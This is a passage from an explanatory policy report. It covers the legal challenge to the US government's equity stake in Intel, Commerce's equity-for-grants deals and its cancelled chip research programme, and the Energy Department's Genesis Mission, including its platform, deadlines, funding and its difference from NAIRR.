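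Richard Paisner, the shareholder, sued Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department on Intel's behalf (a derivative suit) in a Delaware state court in March 2026. He argues that only Congress can make the government part-owner of a public company and that it has not done so, which would make the contract void. He wants the court to cancel the shares. He also argues that Intel received nothing meaningful for them, and quotes Trump's "zero" post as proof. This second argument is weaker, because Intel got its money early and without having to meet the milestones.

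Paisner also accuses the directors of giving in to extortion and of protecting their own jobs through the voting agreement. Commerce moved the case to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

In November 2026, newly unredacted court papers revealed much more about the pressure on Intel. WIRED reported on them first, and *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarised its account. According to Intel's notes of a call, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro told the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary prepared for Intel's directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but added that "rejection will have consequences" he couldn't predict. He also urged Intel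 to think about how a friendly administration could help it, for example in its dealings with customers.

The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as not "attractive to the company" in their current form. The directors approved the deal two days later.

In a motion to dismiss the case, Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated rather than simply giving in, and that it won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Intel's notes and minutes show only its side of the conversations, but Intel made them at the time, before there was a lawsuit, and they are hard to reconcile with an ordinary commercial negotiation. Both accounts could be partly true, since the board may have improved the terms of a deal it didn't feel free to reject. Proof of pressure would help Paisner's case against the directors more than it would help his claim that the law forbids the stake.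 The court will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

A commentary from CFR, the foreign policy think tank, welcomed the suit because, it argued, shareholders were doing what Congress seemed unable to do. It counted about 30 deals in which the administration had taken stakes in companies, many outside the chip industry.

### From Intel to start-ups

Intel remains unusual among the companies that won grants under Biden. Commerce amended the contracts of 14 of them between January 2025 and April 2026, but GAO found only one other amendment that involved equity, a warrant from a company it didn't name. The milestone system still applies to the rest. By April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion in factory grants, 60 percent of it to Intel.

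Commerce now considers how much equity a new applicant offers when it decides the size of a factory award. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and magnet factories, gave the government shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same amount, and warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan.

Commerce has also used the law's research money to acquire equity in companies. In December 2025 it agreed to give xLight, a start-up, $150 million in exchange for a stake. xLight wants to use particle accelerators to produce the extreme ultraviolet light that prints the finest patterns on chips. By June 2026 Commerce had also awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new chip materials, and $250 million to I-Pulse, both in exchange for equity.

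On 29 July, Commerce signed letters of intent with seven more companies, offering $874 million in total, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* (2026). The funding is mainly for AI technology. GlobalFoundries would receive up to $300 million to put optical connections next to AI processors, which would move data faster and with less energy. Kepler would get up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for technology to stack and connect chips. The other four, Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA and Aeluma, would share $189 million. As a condition of the funding, Commerce would take a "minority, non-controlling equity stake in each company." The letters were preliminary, and Commerce still had to examine the companies before making final awards.

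In September, Commerce completed five quantum computing awards worth up to $775 million, also in exchange for equity (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). In October, it announced up to $389 million for four companies working on power chips and materials (Evertiq, 2026, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*). Another award, of up to $38 million to the quantum company Diraq, followed on 24 November (NIST, 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*).

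These deals are easier to defend than Intel's in that the companies applied knowing the government might want shares, whereas Intel already had a contract. The law also offers more support for some of them, because it requires Commerce to set up an investment fund for chip start-ups. But Commerce must do this in partnership with the private sector, and GAO found that it began offering investments under this provision in April 2026 without consulting industry.

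### What happened to the research programme

Commerce could fund these research deals largely because it had cancelled Biden's plans for the money. By July 2026 it had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion research budget.

The largest had gone to Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration chose to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the law requires. Natcast was to receive $7.4 billion for it. The centre resembled NAIRR in that universities and companies would share equipment that few could afford alone. Natcast had signed up 200 members and was setting up three sites. One, in New York, would have let members work with extreme ultraviolet machines, and another, in Arizona, would have let them build and test new designs before mass production.

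Commerce cancelled Natcast's award in August 2025, the same month as the Intel deal. It argued that Natcast's creation had broken a law that bars agencies from setting up corporations to do government work unless Congress specifically authorises them. The Justice Department had earlier approved the arrangement but reversed itself after finding errors in its reasoning. The administration's critics were demanding the same clear permission from Congress for the Intel deal that it was insisting on for Natcast. The two cases involve different legal questions, since Intel is an existing company and doesn't carry out Commerce's duties.

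Natcast laid off its entire staff and closed in September. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to leases and other closing costs. GAO estimated that the change of plan also wasted at least two years of preparation.

Other parts of the programme fared little better. In December 2025, Commerce ended a $285 million award for an institute on digital twins, which are detailed computer models of production lines that engineers can use to test changes. It cancelled one of three $100 million awards for advanced packaging, the technology for connecting several chips into one unit, and by July had not decided what to do with the other two. NIST's own laboratory research is the main part that has continued. Its scientists have started 65 projects on measuring and testing chips, 64 of which were still running in May 2026.

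Commerce now plans to run the technology center itself. It published a charter in April 2026 that lists the Defense Department, DOE and NSF as members, but by May it had not contacted any of them about it. Its call for research proposals favours AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Semiconductors are also a priority of the Genesis Mission. In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, Cytera (2026) sees a wider shift from subsidising chip factories to supporting many of the technologies behind AI computing.

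That shift may suit AI companies, but a federal stake in a start-up doesn't give a university access to a machine. GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements on shared research and training. It asked Commerce to produce one within a year, and Commerce agreed.

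## What is the Genesis Mission building, and who pays for it?

The Genesis Mission is the Trump administration's attempt to connect the Department of Energy's (DOE's) supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into one system that scientists can use through AI. DOE starts from a stronger position than the Commerce Department did with its chip research centre, because it already owns much of the equipment. In 2022, DOE's Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, became the first in the official rankings to pass a billion billion calculations per second.

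### What DOE had already started

Biden's Executive Order 14110 told DOE to work with companies and universities on foundation models for science. These are large models, trained on broad data, that researchers can adapt to many tasks. In July 2024 DOE proposed doing this on a much larger scale through FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology). FASST would prepare DOE's data for AI, build the computers, develop safe and trustworthy models, and apply them to science, energy and national security. A Senate bill from Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for FASST over five years, but Congress didn't pass it.

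Genesis has much the same design under a new name, and some of the same foundations. Its American Science Cloud, which links the laboratories' computers and data, builds on a DOE programme called Integrated Research Infrastructure, according to slides from the Department of Energy (2026). In 2023 DOE chose the Jefferson laboratory in Virginia to lead a new data facility under that programme, and Jefferson's staff have since built parts of the Genesis platform.

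The clearest omission from the Genesis order is FASST's work on trustworthy models. The order has detailed requirements on cybersecurity, user vetting and data access, but it doesn't direct DOE to study whether the models themselves are safe or reliable. Unlike FASST, it sets firm deadlines and gives the White House a coordinating role.

### The order and the platform

Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 with the White House's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying it out, and he chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, to lead it. Kratsios, the OSTP director, coordinates the other agencies. The order's six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

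The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. The Department of Energy made that promise in a press release issued the same day as the order, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The order itself does not include the goal.

The order calls the system the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to combine supercomputers, datasets, scientific foundation models, AI agents and automated laboratories. A project led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign shows what each part is for. The team wants a better way to extract rare-earth elements, which are used in magnets and electronics, from domestic sources. These elements are hard to separate because their ions have nearly the same size and charge, so the chemists are designing molecules called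 ligands that bind one element more tightly than its neighbours and change how tightly they bind when they gain or lose electrons at an electrode.

On a finished platform, the work could go like this:

1. The chemists collect existing measurements of how known ligands bind each element.
2. A supercomputer simulates thousands of new ligands to fill the gaps in the data.
3. A foundation model trained on both sets of data learns to predict how an untested ligand will behave, much faster than a full simulation could.
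4. An AI agent uses the model to pick promising candidates, sends the best of them back for more careful simulation, and plans experiments.
5. An automated laboratory makes and tests the few that remain, and the results, including the failures, go back into the dataset.

The last step is likely to be the slowest, since a computer can rank a million molecules while a robot is still making the first. The order also required the least for this step. DOE had to review its existing robotic laboratories but had no deadline for connecting them.

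The parts DOE has shown in public mostly concern access. Users log in once with an account from their own institution, choose a commercial AI model through a "Model Access Gateway" and receive a key that lets their software use it. They don't have to negotiate a purchase with the company first. They can then connect the model to simulation tools and laboratory datasets, or add their own tools. The laboratories have separate security rules and accounts, and an Oak Ridge director said single sign-on had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

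### Were the deadlines met?

| Due date | DOE's task under the order | What DOE has shown publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House at least 20 research challenges | A list of 26, published in February |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify available computers, storage and networks | First infrastructure partners, named in a March presentation |
| 24 March (120 days) | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more | Data services still in design in late March |
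| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear |
| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability on at least one challenge | A video of the platform, shown on 22 July |

DOE probably met the first deadline, which only required it to send its list to Kratsios. He then had 30 days to review and expand the list, and the publication date in the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) fits that schedule.

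The evidence on the most important deadline, in August, is mixed. DOE demonstrated the platform a month early, at a summit in Washington on 22 July. The demonstration followed several delays and was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." At the same event, the director of the Savannah River laboratory looked forward to using it "as it emerges".

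The order required DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, if it had the money, so the video may have been enough. A stricter test would be whether an outside team had used the platform to get a useful result on one of the challenges by 21 August. DOE had selected its first large group of outside teams only on the day of the summit, and there is no clear public sign that any of them had done this.

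### The first year's projects

DOE opened its main competition in March 2026, offering $293 million for work on 21 of the challenges. It received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July it selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Companies are more prominent as partners, making up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. Most projects are in Phase I, which is for small teams. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

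In October DOE added 12 larger Phase II projects worth $159 million, along with six small ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a digital twin of its experimental fusion machine. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. DOE now counts 297 projects at 369 institutions.

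On the same day, the Department of Energy (DOE) announced $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*) and a graduate fellowship. Fellows will train in both AI and a science and spend time at national laboratories and companies, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). DOE has also expanded the mission's scope. In August it invited partners to help build scientific models with openly available weights, and in September it announced a $215 million quantum computing initiative (Bracken, 2026, *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race*).

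The figures that DOE highlighted on the mission's first anniversary count projects, partners and machines, but don't measure scientific results. One project, GridFM 2.0, has a target of simulating up to a billion scenarios for the electric grid in 24 hours. Most teams started only in the summer or autumn, so it would be unfair to expect much more. The order requires an annual report on "measurable scientific advances", with the first due on 24 November 2026, but the report goes to the president and DOE doesn't have to publish it.

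In its anniversary fact sheet, the Department of Energy credits the mission with bringing a supercomputer called Lux online at Oak Ridge in less than a year. But the department and the chip designer AMD had announced Lux in October 2025, a month before Trump signed the order.

### Why DOE now writes "Super Intelligence"

Since the autumn, DOE's pages on the mission have used the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI" for the same technology. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to replace the older term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence.

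The legal definition is still the one for AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using "AI" in December. The label is confusing because AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A DOE project that "uses SI" to design a chip may use only a specialised machine-learning model. DOE has also applied the label retroactively. Its anniversary fact sheet describes the November 2025 order as an effort to harness Super Intelligence, a term that does not appear in the order.

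### Who pays

The order committed no money, as McKenzie pointed out at the time in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025). Trump's tax law of July 2025 had already provided a modest $150 million to prepare DOE's data and start work on AI models for science. Otherwise the mission depends on agencies' existing budgets and on companies.

The largest figure attached to Genesis is the $5 billion that federal agencies committed at the July summit (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). About 15 agencies are behind it, including NASA, NSF and the health and defence departments. It is unclear how much each will contribute or how much of the money is new, though probably not much of it is. Congress had not passed any 2027 appropriations for the mission by the summit, so the agencies could promise only money they already had or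 hoped to get. An agency could also meet part of its commitment by relabelling AI research it had already planned.

Companies have pledged $2.5 billion to the Genesis Mission, up from just over $800 million in July. In December 2025 DOE signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the consortium it set up afterwards has about 70 members. The companies' contributions are mostly computing time and access to models. If they value these at retail prices, the contributions cost them less than $2.5 billion. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) reports that the companies also hope for revenue later. A laboratory that builds its research around one company's model will find it expensive to switch when the free access ends.

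DOE had allocated $250 million in awards by July, and the October projects bring the total to about $409 million, well above the $293 million it originally offered. Some of the awards last several years, so DOE may be counting on future budgets to pay for them.

### Is other science paying for it?

News reports have accused Gil's office of diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed this in a November 2026 interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He told another reporter that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had been lobbying Congress for months.

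The 2026 budget gives the accusation some support. Congress gave DOE's Office of Science, the largest federal funder of physical science, about $8.4 billion, only slightly more than in 2025, so most of what DOE spends on Genesis is money it can't spend on something else. The $293 million competition equals about 3.5 percent of the office's budget. Running laboratories and large facilities takes up much of the $8.4 billion, so the loss probably falls more heavily on grants to individual research groups.

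However, some of the money is going to fields that DOE has supported for decades. The October awards include an MIT project on the theory of quarks and a Berkeley project on running particle accelerators. Those physicists still have DOE funding, though now for work that uses AI. Researchers are more likely to lose out if their questions don't suit AI or don't match one of the challenges. Budget totals don't show whether DOE took money from particular programmes that were already expecting it, which is the more serious version of the charge.

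The administration's 2027 request proposed the shift openly. It would cut the Office of Science, fund new AI supercomputers and give DOE's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion. Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft from November would instead cap Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. The cap would limit how much DOE could move into the mission from the rest of those offices' budgets, which suggests that at least some senators take the concern seriously.

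Congress has not passed a final bill. DOE is operating at 2026 levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

### What would it mean to double productivity?

Research productivity is the amount of useful science produced per dollar or per researcher. Doubling it in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimated that American research productivity had instead been falling by about half every 13 years, because each new advance took more researchers than the one before.

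Outputs are harder to measure than inputs, which are fairly easy to count. The number of papers is a poor measure because AI makes papers easier to write, whether or not they contain anything new. Citations and patents take years to accumulate. Speed is easier to measure, but GridFM could simulate a billion grid scenarios in a day without speeding up the construction of any power lines. Cutting the science budget could even raise measured productivity for a while, since papers from earlier grants would keep appearing as spending fell.

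DOE would also have to separate the mission's effect from that of AI in general, because scientists outside Genesis can buy access to many of the same commercial models, which keep improving. DOE could reasonably compare teams that narrowly won awards with teams that narrowly lost, and have experts judge the results after several years without knowing which teams had won. It is well placed to do this because it has thousands of applications to draw on. Its launch announcement gave no baseline or measure for the goal, so it is not yet clear what would count as missing it.

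### How it differs from NAIRR

Genesis and NAIRR both offer researchers computers and AI models, and they serve some of the same people. The University of Washington, where David Baker used NAIRR computer time to model proteins, now leads a Genesis project on designing enzymes. But NAIRR applicants propose their own research questions, while Genesis applicants have to fit theirs to a list of challenges. DOE drew up the first 26, and the list has since grown to 33 as other agencies joined. DOE must review the list every year with Kratsios and in line with the administration's priorities. A sociologist studying how teenagers use chatbots could ask NAIRR for computing time, but her project would fit none of the order's six fields.

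Genesis gives its winners research funding as well as access to the platform, whereas NAIRR doesn't pay for salaries. Genesis is also more selective, and its security is stricter because the platform is also meant to serve nuclear weapons laboratories and may hold classified or proprietary data. NAIRR is easier for a small college to use, and it supports teaching as well as research.

Genesis and NAIRR have little formal connection. The Genesis order doesn't mention NAIRR, although it directs agencies to align their AI programmes with the mission and avoid duplicating one another's work. NSF takes part in Genesis, DOE has lent machines to NAIRR since the pilot began, and the new NAIRR Operations Center regards its work as aligned with the mission. It is still unclear whether researchers with a NAIRR allocation will be able to use it on the Genesis platform.
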